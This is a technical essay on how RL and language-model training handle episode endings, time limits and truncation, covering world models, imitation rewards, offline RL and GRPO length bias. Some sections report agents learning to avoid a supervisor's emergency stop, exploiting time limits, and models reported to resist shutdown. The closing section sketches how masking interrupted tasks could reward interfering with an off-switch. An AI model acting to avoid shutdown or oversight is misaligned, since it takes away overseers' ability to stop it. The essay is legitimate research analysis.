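Only some recent world models predict when an episode will end. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), which changes how Dreamer learns its internal representation, describes a model with a continuation predictor and a term for it in the training loss.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict what a text-based game will print after each possible action. The only reward is 1 for completing the task within 40 steps, with no discount, so the value of a state is the probability of success. An action gets a value of 1 if the predicted text shows success and 0 if it shows that the episode has ended without success. Otherwise, a value network estimates the value of the predicted situation. It is correct to count the time limit as an ending, because the limit is part of the task and the agent sees a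 step counter.

This method can predict an ending only if the game signals it. ScienceWorld does, but in ALFWorld, the other game studied, there is no such signal, so the value network scores every predicted situation as if play continued. Gao and colleagues also measured how much it helps to recognize a successful ending one step ahead, by letting an ALFWorld agent choose among four proposed actions after trying each in a copy of the game. Majority vote succeeded in 56.9 percent of games. Taking any action that immediately completed the task, and voting otherwise, raised this to 59.5 percent. Choosing by the value network's estimate of each resulting situation raised it to 70.4 percent, so most of the gain came from scoring situations in which the game had not ended.

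*DreamTest* (2026) uses a world model to find situations in which a trained agent is likely to fail. The model predicts the chance of termination at each imagined step. Multiplying this by the chance of reaching that step gives the weight for the predicted chance of failure there. If the imagined episode stops before the weights add up to one, the last step gets the remainder. For example, with a 10 percent chance of termination at each of three steps, the initial weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. The remaining 0.729 is the chance that the episode would have continued, so the missing mass here represents survival rather than death. Adding it to the last step gives 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81, whereas Solomonoff's method of rescaling would give 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The designers had to choose where to put the missing mass, and their choice makes the last imagined state count for much more.

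Other systems end an imagined future for reasons unrelated to the world it describes. *RISE* (2026) ends one when another step seems unlikely to improve the plan enough to be worthwhile, or when it reaches a maximum depth. The standard algorithm in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) runs for a fixed number of steps. Its four components encode observations, update a memory, predict the next internal state and decode that state into an observation, but none of them predicts an ending.

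A trained agent's world model can represent damage if its training data include what happens afterward. It might predict that a robot that has fallen down the stairs will lie still and receive no reward, much as AIXI might expect black images after an anvil lands on its computer. But if the recordings stop at the moment of the fall, the model has no data on what comes next and may predict that the robot will keep walking.

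## Experiments on endings and behaviour in reinforcement learning

Engineers can use the terminal flag to test the formal rules. They can change how a program treats an ending, keep the task the same, and see whether the program behaves differently. Most similar experiments had another purpose, such as fixing a time limit that harmed training.

### One emergency stop, two ways to record it

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), whether a program learns to avoid being stopped depends almost entirely on whether stops are flagged as true endings or as truncations. The program plays Lunar Lander, firing a simulated spacecraft's engines to set it down on a landing area. It first learns by copying demonstrations, then improves under a supervisor who can press an emergency stop, which ends the episode. Normally each stop subtracts 1 point,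 and a second term in the objective penalizes any departure from the original behaviour. In one experiment, Pronovost and colleagues removed the 1-point penalty but flagged every stop as a true ending. The program still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. Their remedy is to treat a stop as a truncation.

The program avoided termination, as the recursive value predicts when rewards are positive. Pronovost and colleagues explain that it can't collect further reward once the episode has ended, but their equations contain no further reward to collect. When stops carry no penalty, the only term left is the penalty for departing from the original behaviour. That penalty is zero for a program that doesn't change, and an ended episode is also worth zero, so an exact optimizer would have no reason to change. Something else must have added a positive amount at each step. A possible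 source is the narrow bell curve that approximates the original behaviour. For the lander's two controls its peak density is about 64, and the logarithm of that, about 4.2, could act as a small bonus per step. A negative constant at each step should have made the program seek the stops instead.

Endings can also change behaviour by cutting off data, even when the agent values them correctly. In further runs with stops treated as truncations, Pronovost and colleagues added false stops at random. When a typical successful episode had a 99 percent chance of a false stop, the success rate fell from 99 to 61 percent. When the supervisor instead missed 99 percent of the steps that called for a stop, the success rate fell only to 95 percent. They attribute the larger drop to the agent never seeing what would have followed the false stops.

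### Time limits and impatience

In 2017, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* tested the same choice between ending and truncation on a small grid. Reaching one corner gave a reward of 50, and reaching the opposite corner gave 20. Each move gave a reward of −1, and an episode stopped after three steps unless the agent reached a goal first. The agent learned to head for the larger goal from every square when the limit was treated as a truncation, but for the nearer goal when it was treated as an ending.

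The paper's formula for the second case shows why. Away from the goals, one step in three is the last of its episode, so the best neighbouring value counts only two thirds of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of a square is −1 plus 0.66 times the value of its best neighbour.

| Steps from the larger goal | Value with truncation | Value with a false ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 |
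| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 43.1 | 6.9 |

The square next to the smaller goal is worth 19 to an agent that goes to that goal. An agent five steps from the larger goal should forgo that 19, but the false ending makes it stay. The time limit arrives wherever the agent goes, so the agent can't seek or avoid it, and a zero-valued ending acts here as a smaller discount factor. The program kept its values in a table and trained until they settled, so the effect comes from the objective and not from an inaccurate network.

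The same correction matters for larger tasks. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. A program that trained on episodes of only 200 steps and treated the limit as a truncation could keep it hopping for at least a million steps.

In another grid, each step gave a reward of −1 and episodes stopped after 200 steps. A larger store of past experience made the agent learn much more slowly when it treated the limit as an ending, but made little difference when it treated the limit as a truncation. According to the paper, the places where time runs out change as the agent improves, so old records contain endings that no longer fit its behaviour.

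When a time limit is part of the task, a program that is given the remaining time learns to exploit the limit. On a 300-step version of Hopper, such a program jumped forward just before the limit and let the robot fall, which the paper calls a "photo finish". The fall doesn't reduce the program's total reward, because no reward is counted after the limit whether or not the robot is upright.

In one driving task, a collision is always worth zero, but whether the agent should risk one depends on the time left. The agent waits in a queue of cars, nine places from an exit that gives a reward of 1. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8, but ends the episode in a collision with probability 0.1. With unlimited time, staying in the queue always reaches the exit, while constant overtaking does so only about 35 percent of the time. With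 exactly nine steps left, the chances of reaching it are 0.2 percent for staying and 13 percent for overtaking. A collision therefore forfeits less expected reward when time is short, and the program with a clock learned to adjust its risk to the remaining time and distance.

### The sign of an imitation reward

In imitation learning, a program learns its reward from an expert's demonstrations, so its designers may not notice whether that reward is positive or negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines a family of methods that train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's steps from the program's. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. One common reward is −ln(1 − D), which is always positive, and another is ln D, which is always negative. With either one, the reward after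 an episode ends is zero.

To see how much the sign contributes, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5. The positive formula then gives 0.69 at every step, whatever the robot does. On Hopper, a program with this reward scored about 1,000 without any demonstrations, which was a third of the expert's score and better than a program that copied the expert's actions directly. The negative formula would give −0.69 at every step. The two rewards differ only by a constant, but under the recursive value the robot should stay up with the positive one and fall with the negative one.

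A positive reward does harm when the expert finishes quickly. In an example with three states, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while another agent returns from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for the step from 1 to 2, 1.10 for the step to the goal and about 0 for the step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth 1.78 and the detour 2.44, so a program trained on these rewards learns to delay reaching the goal.

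Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by adding an absorbing state after each ending and letting the discriminator assign its reward. Suppose the discriminator can't distinguish the expert from the program there, so the absorbing state also gives a reward of 0.69 per step. If the other rewards stay the same, the expert's route now has a return about 0.69 higher than the detour's, because delaying the ending no longer adds reward. This absorbing state is Martin and colleagues' death state with a learned reward instead of zero.

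Another method is to add the absorbing state's total value, γr/(1 − γ), directly to the last reward. The objective is the same, but Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable in training than learning the value step by step, so a correct rule for endings can still fail for numerical reasons.

They also tried a robot arm that has to reach a block as fast as possible. With the positive reward and no absorbing state, the program failed completely to imitate 600 human demonstrations, while their full method succeeded. The full method, as described, also uses a third reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), so the treatment of endings may not be the only cause of the difference. They tested that treatment separately in other runs, where they kept the third reward and switched the learned reward for the absorbing state on and off.

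The third reward can be positive or negative, but it tends to be negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognizes an untrained program. At D = 0.2, for example, it is −1.39 per step. Kostrikov and colleagues report that programs without a learned absorbing reward often finished episodes early for this reason. The rule for endings stays the same during training, but the program's attitude to termination changes with the sign of the reward, which depends on how well the discriminator is doing.

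### Constants added on purpose

Engineers sometimes add a constant to every reward to speed up learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this in a way that leaves the value of an ending consistent with the other rewards. In potential-based shaping, each move from state s to state s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a score chosen by the designer. Such a term doesn't change which policy is best, provided that terminal states have a score of zero. The paper adds b/(γ − 1) to the score of every other state. For a move between ordinary states, this contributes

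(γ − 1) · b/(γ − 1) = b

The method adds b to the reward for each ordinary step and b/(1 − γ) to the reward for a move into a terminal state. If b = −1 and γ = 0.99, it subtracts 1 at each ordinary step and 100 at an ending, which equals the discounted total of subtracting 1 at every step from then on. The method therefore shifts the default reward along with the rest. The paper warns that large rewards at terminal states can make training harder, much as Kostrikov and colleagues found for their direct formula.

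Adding a plain constant to the reward does not compensate in this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trains a program to adjust a genetic algorithm as the algorithm searches for a string of all ones. The reward at each step is the improvement minus the computation used, plus a constant of ±1, ±3 or ±5. With positive constants, training failed completely on strings longer than 50 bits.

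If a run ends when the search succeeds, as is usual for this problem, the recursive value offers an explanation. A positive constant rewards the program for every step before success, so the program may learn to prolong the search. The paper instead studies the constant's effect on exploration. If rewards are negative, a program whose value estimates start near zero will overrate untried actions and so try more of them. Both effects make positive constants worse. One could separate them by also adding a reward of b/(1 − γ) when the search succeeds, which would restore the original objective and keep the shift in ordinary rewards.

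*Stable but Wrong* (2026) trains agents with the true reward for a million steps on Hopper or its two-legged relative, Walker2d, then contaminates the training signal by adding a constant to every reward for up to a million more steps. It measures performance by the true reward. The paper describes this shift as unable to change the sign of an action's advantage (how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average), which would be correct if episodes never ended. In both tasks, however, a fall ends the episode, so a negative shift also reduces how much reward the agent loses by falling. An expert on Hopper earns about 3 points per step, so the shift would have to be below about −3 before its total reward for a run became negative.

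### Staying where the data are

Offline reinforcement learning trains a program on a fixed set of recordings. The program can't try actions out during training, so nothing corrects it if it overrates one that the recordings don't cover. Many methods therefore assume the worst about such actions. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that a robot trained with this assumption can stay upright even when the reward is nonsense.

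They replaced the rewards in the recordings with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. In these runs they also deleted the recorded falls, because a program trained on recordings that include falls can fall over and still stay within what they cover. To measure the effect of the deletion alone, they also deleted the falls while keeping the true reward. The table gives the average number of steps before a fall, out of a possible 1,000, after training on Hopper recordings of random actions. Those recordings lasted 22 steps on average.

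| Method | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero reward, falls deleted | Negated reward, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 79 | 567 | 714 | 959 |
| PSPI | 99 | 517 | 355 | 749 |
| IQL | 109 | 15 | 137 | 12 |
| CQL | 48 | 17 | 42 | 6 |

The first two columns come close to comparing two formal rules under the same reward. When the data include falls, a fall leads to a flagged ending worth zero. When they don't, what follows the last recorded upright position is unknown, and ATAC and PSPI, the two methods here with a mathematical guarantee of pessimism, give it a low value. Their settings allow that value to reach −200 or below. The robot stayed up more than five times as long without the falls in the data. With the reward negated, an ending worth zero would make a quick fall attractive, but ATAC kept the robot up almost to the time limit. An agent that maximizes the Choquet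 integral also avoids missing mass whatever the sign of its rewards.

This comparison has several weaknesses. Li and colleagues tuned how pessimistic each method was separately for each condition, by testing in the real task. Deleting the falls also removes data as well as terminal flags. On recordings from a better policy, the deletion made little difference to ATAC, which went from 808 steps to 840. IQL and CQL did worse without the falls. Li and colleagues suspect that these methods' value estimates become less stable without terminal flags to anchor them, which would be a training error that hides any effect of the objective.

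HalfCheetah serves as a control. Its episodes never end early, so staying within the recordings doesn't favour good behaviour. The programs with wrong rewards mostly did no better there than the recordings.

In robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the same pessimism led programs to seek an ending. Li and colleagues flagged success as a true ending, while failed attempts stopped after 500 steps without that flag. With the reward negated, every step gave a reward between 0 and 1, so under the recursive value a program should put off success for ever. Yet ATAC and PSPI generally succeeded at least as often as a program that copied the recordings. They value a flagged success at zero, but a failed attempt leads to situations the recordings don't cover, which they value as low as −1,000, so they can do best by reaching the known ending.

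### A halting state for unknown territory

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) had already made a pessimistic default explicit in *MOReL*. Their method trains four world models on recorded experience and compares their predictions. If the predictions differ by more than a threshold, the method treats the situation as unknown and moves the simulated agent to a halting state, where the reward is −κ at every step forever. In the theory, κ is the maximum size of any reward, positive or negative, so no outcome can be worse than halting. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this pessimistic model exceeds its true value by at most an amount that depends on the model's errors. In practice, they set the halting reward 30 to 200 points below the lowest recorded reward.

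This halting state represents ignorance, as missing mass does in Wyeth and Hutter's interpretation. When the models disagree, the robot's real episode continues and only their predictions become unreliable. The method avoids such situations because its designers assigned them a low value.

Kidambi and colleagues compared the method with a version that trusts its model everywhere. That version comes closest to normalization, because it gives all the probability to further states. At first it did about as well as several earlier methods. But on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d its real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred updates, which suggests that it had learned to exploit errors in its model. The full method improved steadily and reached 3,642 points on Hopper, compared with 2,774 for the best earlier method on the same recordings. The penalty protects the program from its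 own prediction errors, so the comparison doesn't show how it would respond to a correctly predicted risk of ending.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that disagreement between models only approximates the quantity in the theory, the model's true prediction error. On HalfCheetah recordings from other policies, they found a rank correlation of 0.79 between the two, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was only 0.58 for policies that had learned to exploit the model, so disagreement is a less reliable warning in the situations where a warning is most useful.

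*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction, but its absorbing state gives zero reward. As with AIXI, zero is a pessimistic default only if rewards are never negative. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, the agent would do best by going to unfamiliar states.

### When the predicted ending is wrong

All these methods depend on recognizing an ending. *RIFT* (2026) studies programs that reuse data from one task in another and have to generate some of the transitions. Its method predicts the next state and then tests whether that predicted state ends the task, so an error in the state can cause an error in the termination flag. The paper's bound on the resulting loss of reward has a separate term for errors in the flag, and this term disappears for tasks that never end.

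A predicted state gets the wrong flag only if the prediction error moves it across the boundary between states that end the episode and states that don't. If a robot counts as fallen once it leans past a certain angle, a small error matters only when the robot is just short of that angle. A model can therefore be accurate on average and still mispredict the endings that matter most for a careful policy. The bound limits the loss, but it doesn't show whether the error makes the program risk an ending too often or too rarely.

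### An experiment with deliberate missing mass

None of these experiments varies a world model's missing probability mass while keeping the task the same. Pronovost and colleagues come closest, but they changed the flags in the training data of a program with no world model. Li and colleagues changed the data itself.

A direct test could use a task with two actions, a plain one and a marked one, that lead to visibly different states and never end the episode. An engineer would train a Dreamer-style world model on this task, lower its predicted continuation probability after the marked action from 1 to 0.99, and keep the model frozen so that further training doesn't correct the change. The engineer would then train new policies entirely on futures the model imagines. The real task, the recorded data and every other prediction would stay the same, so any difference in the policies' choices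 could come only from the missing 1 percent.

Varying the marked action's reward would show how much the missing mass affects the agent's choices. The table gives the reward above which the agent should choose the marked action when γ = 0.99, assuming the agent still receives the reward for the last step before an ending.

| Rule for the missing 1 percent | Plain action pays 1 | Plain action pays −1 |
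|---|---|---|
| Zero-valued ending | 1.99 | −1.99 |
| Normalization | 1 | −1 |
| Default reward of −10 per step | 11.9 | 7.9 |

When rewards are positive, a program that assigns zero value to ending should require almost double the reward to risk an ending. When rewards are negative, it should accept almost double the losses to reach one. A normalized program should require no extra reward to risk an ending in either case, while a program with the pessimistic default should require a large extra reward in both.

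With Dreamer, the engineer would need to change the continuation probability where it affects the value of an imagined future, but not where it sets the weight of later steps in training. Otherwise the program would also learn less from what follows the marked action, and a poor choice there might reflect a lack of practice. Repeating the runs with different random starting points would show how much the thresholds vary from training error alone.

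## How language models end their output

A Dreamer agent's world model predicts the end of an episode with a separate part of the network. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and marks the end with an extra token. Each text in its training data ends with this end-of-text token. When the model later produces the token, the program running the model stops generating text. At every step, the probabilities of all the tokens, including the end-of-text token, add up to one.

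### Texts that never stop

If we remove the end-of-text token from the possible next tokens, the remaining probabilities add up to less than one, as they do in a semimeasure. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, show that this correspondence with semimeasures is exact. The end token's probability after a text x is the probability that the complete text is x, given that it begins with x. This is the conditional missing mass of a semimeasure.

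A language model is meant to describe finite texts, so it can lose probability mass to texts that never stop, whereas the semimeasures behind AIXI describe endless histories and lose mass to histories that stop. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a model writes only the letters a and b. At the start and after every a, it writes a with probability 0.7, writes b with probability 0.2 and ends the text with probability 0.1. After a b, it always writes another b. The finite texts have a total probability of 0.1 + 0.07 + 0.049 + …, or 1/3. With the remaining probability of 2/3, the model eventually starts writing b's and never stops, even though its probabilities add up to one at every step.

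Du and colleagues call a language model tight if endless texts have a total probability of zero. Let qₜ be the probability that a text ends at position t, given that it has not ended earlier. The probability that a text continues past position n is (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ). The model is tight exactly when some qₜ equals 1 or the sum q₁ + q₂ + … is infinite. Calculating qₜ is often impractical because it is an average over all texts that reach position t. It is easier to find a lower bound f(t) on the probability of ending at position t that holds for every preceding text. If the sum f(1) + f(2) + … is infinite, the model is tight.

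A model can be tight without being able to end at every step. One that ends with probability 0.1 at every even position and never at an odd one is tight. Conversely, a model that can always end may still leak if its end probabilities shrink too fast:

End probabilities 1/(eᵗ + 1) for t = 0, 1, 2, …: 0.5, 0.27, 0.12, 0.05, …
Chance of never ending: 0.5 × 0.73 × 0.88 × 0.95 × … ≈ 0.298

Finite texts get the remaining 0.702. If the end probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance that the model is still writing after n tokens is 1/(n + 1). This goes to zero as n grows, so the model is tight, though the average length of its texts is infinite. For the same reason, an agent has a nonzero chance of lasting forever only if its risks of ending at each step have a finite sum.

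Du and colleagues prove that a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is always tight if it has a fixed number of layers. Its vocabulary is finite, so its inputs are bounded, and a fixed number of continuous layers keeps its outputs bounded however long the text becomes. The end token's score therefore can't fall arbitrarily far below the others, so its probability stays above some positive constant. A recurrent network updates an internal state at each token, and that state can grow with the length of the text. The model with end probabilities 1/(eᵗ + 1) is one such network.

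The guarantee for Transformers is weak in practice. If the end token's score can be 20 lower than that of each of 100,000 other tokens, its probability can be as low as 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which allows texts averaging about 50 trillion tokens. The theorem also assumes that the program samples from all the tokens. Many programs first drop the unlikely ones, and if the end token is among them at every step, the text never ends. Suwandi notes that normalized next-token probabilities alone don't guarantee termination. To apply his theorems to language models, he therefore sets a maximum length and a rule that forces each response to finish within it.

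### Networks that learn from random programs

A network can also learn to approximate Solomonoff's mixture directly, and its designers then have to decide how to handle programs that stop printing. *Learning Universal Predictors* trains networks on the output of random programs written in a language with seven instructions. Each program runs for up to 1,000 steps and contributes at most 256 symbols. The networks learn to predict each symbol from the ones before it. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the predictions would match the mixture over these programs.

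Many programs print fewer than 256 symbols, but most networks need training sequences of a fixed length. The paper describes three ways to fill the gap:

- Fill the rest with a special symbol and train the network to predict it. The network then learns the semimeasure itself, and the special symbol's probability is the missing mass.
- Fill the rest with arbitrary symbols, but ignore the network's predictions after the real output ends. The network then learns the mixture with Solomonoff normalization.
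- Discard every output that is too short. The network then learns the limit-normalized mixture, which favours programs that keep printing.

The researchers chose the second method. It suits networks, whose probabilities add up to one anyway, and it avoids having to determine why a program stopped producing output. For anyone who uses the special symbol, they recommend not training the network to predict it where an output is short only because of the time limit. This requires telling a true ending from a truncation, which no general method can do here. Their programming language has no halt instruction, so every short output comes from a program that was still running when time ran out.

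The choice of programs matters too. Only 0.02 percent of uniformly sampled programs produced output that the researchers considered interesting. They raised this to 2.5 percent by changing how often each instruction appears, making the instruction that prints a symbol almost twice as common and the loop instructions about half as common. Such programs presumably stop producing output less often, so the mixture would have less missing mass. The researchers prove that this kind of reweighting keeps the mixture universal, but two universal mixtures can still assign quite different probabilities to an ending.

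### Answers that reach the length limit

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning. In a typical setup, the model answers mathematics problems, a program checks the final results, and training makes the tokens of successful answers more likely. An answer ends when the model produces the end token or reaches a length limit. An answer cut off at the limit usually contains no final result, so it counts as a failure by default.

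A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets an advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer has no effect, because the average rises by the same amount. But the reward for a cut-off answer relative to the rewards for other answers still matters, much as the default reward for an ended history does.

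*DAPO* (2025) measured the effect of this choice by training Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, with a limit of 20,480 tokens per answer. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The researchers argued that penalizing every cut-off answer adds noise, since it can penalize sound reasoning only for being long. They first masked these answers, so training ignored them. Later they added a graded penalty, which is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then falls steadily to −1 at the limit. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1.

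The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Each row adds one change to the row above it.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Mask cut-off answers | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Add the graded length penalty | 41 |
| Weight all tokens in a group equally | 42 |
| Skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

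Nine of the 20 points gained come from the two changes that concern the limit. Because the researchers added the changes in only one order, the table doesn't show how much each would contribute on its own.

Masking has the side effect of favouring overrunning whenever an attempt looks worse than average, because a masked answer has an advantage of zero, as if it had earned the group's average reward. Suppose a model gets a question right 25 percent of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0, and its current attempt has only a 10 percent chance of success. By the formula for A, finishing the attempt has an expected advantage of (0.10 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.35, while running into the limit gives 0. Solomonoff normalization also gives an ending the average value of the other outcomes, but it averages only over outcomes that follow the particular history and action, so an agent can't gain by ending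 a bad attempt.

In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a pattern that fits this. They trained models to write code and masked different shares of the cut-off answers. With more masking, answers grew faster and settled closer to the length limit, though answers grew about as fast with 30 percent of the eligible ones masked as with all of them masked. Accuracy rose quickly at first and then fell. The growth doesn't prove that the models were avoiding wrong answers, because masking also removes the penalty on long answers that would have succeeded with more room. The researchers' remedy is to mask only a random share of the cut-off answers, and none that have started to repeat themselves.

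Without masking, the limit tends to shorten answers. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit of 3,072 tokens, which cut off about a tenth of the answers at the start of training. That share fell during training, and the paper suggests that the limit selects against long answers. *GlyphBench* (2026) used a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of answers that reached it from 22.55 to 6.54 percent, and the average length from about 12,100 to 7,700 tokens. Better reasoning could also explain both drops, since accuracy rose too.

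*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) uses cut-offs deliberately. When every answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. The method then truncates unusually long answers so that they fail and training makes them less likely.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

Even with the same rewards, how the loss is averaged can affect when a model stops. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, which divides each token's weight by the answer's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

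For example, in a group of four answers, two right and two wrong, the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The last column uses *DAPO*'s alternative, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group.

| Answer | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, *DAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | +0.00125 | +0.0005 |
| Right, 800 tokens | +0.00031 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.00125 | −0.0005 |
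| Wrong, 800 tokens | −0.00031 | −0.0005 |

Each answer includes its end token, so GRPO discourages ending a wrong answer four times as strongly at token 200 as at token 800. It encourages ending a right answer in the same ratio.

GRPO spreads one fixed amount over the whole answer, so each token gets a larger share of a gain if the answer stops early and a smaller share of a loss if it continues. This reverses the incentives under the recursive value, where positive rewards favour continuing and negative ones favour stopping.

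The bias has a limit, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If an answer's length were unrelated to whether it was right, the pushes toward shorter and longer answers would cancel on average. The bias can therefore change the length only if the model has some indication, while writing, of whether its answer is likely to be right. The model would then learn to stop promptly when the answer is probably right and to keep going when it is probably wrong.

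Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation from GRPO, and compared this corrected version with plain GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Answers grew longer at first under both. With plain GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while the corrected version limited the growth and made wrong answers much shorter. The researchers also found the division by length in all five of the open-source programs they checked for PPO, an older training method whose formula doesn't include it. They suspect programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

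*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found related evidence with a simpler training method. A model that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one that learned only from right answers. The guide *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) still advised checking for the bias when answers get longer but not more accurate.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*. They trained the same model on the same data with two losses and kept everything else constant. Answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO, a variant that ignores whole answers instead of individual tokens. They explain that GSPO ignores more wrong answers than right ones, so the push toward long wrong answers no longer cancels the push toward short right ones. Multiplying each answer's loss by its length removed the bias. On AIME 2024, this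 raised accuracy over GSPO by up to 2.9 percent for one model and 6.9 percent for another.

A cost per token acts like a negative constant added to the reward at every step, so it makes early endings more attractive, as the recursive value predicts. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested several length penalties, including one that subtracts a fixed amount for every token, with a larger amount for questions that the model usually gets right. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7 percent with about 6,600 tokens per answer under the best penalty, compared with 19.5 percent and more than 12,000 tokens without one. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, did as well or slightly better when trained without a penalty. Longer answers varied more, but when the researchers sampled many of them for the same question, the most common result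 was right more often.

### Ending an answer and being shut down

These results show that how training treats endings can change when a language model stops writing, but not that it changes how the model responds to being shut down. The end token is an action the model takes, whereas missing mass in the theory of AIXI is the chance that the environment returns nothing. Ending an answer also doesn't deprive the model of later reward, because the checker usually can't give a reward until the answer is complete, and the same model then goes on to the next question.

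A model normally learns about a shutdown by reading about it, for instance in a message that its computer will soon be switched off. How it reacts depends on what it has learned about such messages. A model could predict perfectly where texts end and still disable a shutdown script. Palisade Research reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that some models acted to avoid shutdown in tests. Those tests varied the instructions given to trained models, and no published experiment appears to have traced the behaviour to end tokens, cut-off answers or length normalization.

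A link is most plausible in long tasks that someone can interrupt. If training counts an interrupted task as a failure, a model that can prevent the interruption earns more reward by doing so. If training masks interrupted tasks, they count as average, so training rewards preventing an interruption only when the task is going better than average. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model that differ only in this rule, giving both access to the off-switch, and comparing how often each interferes with it.
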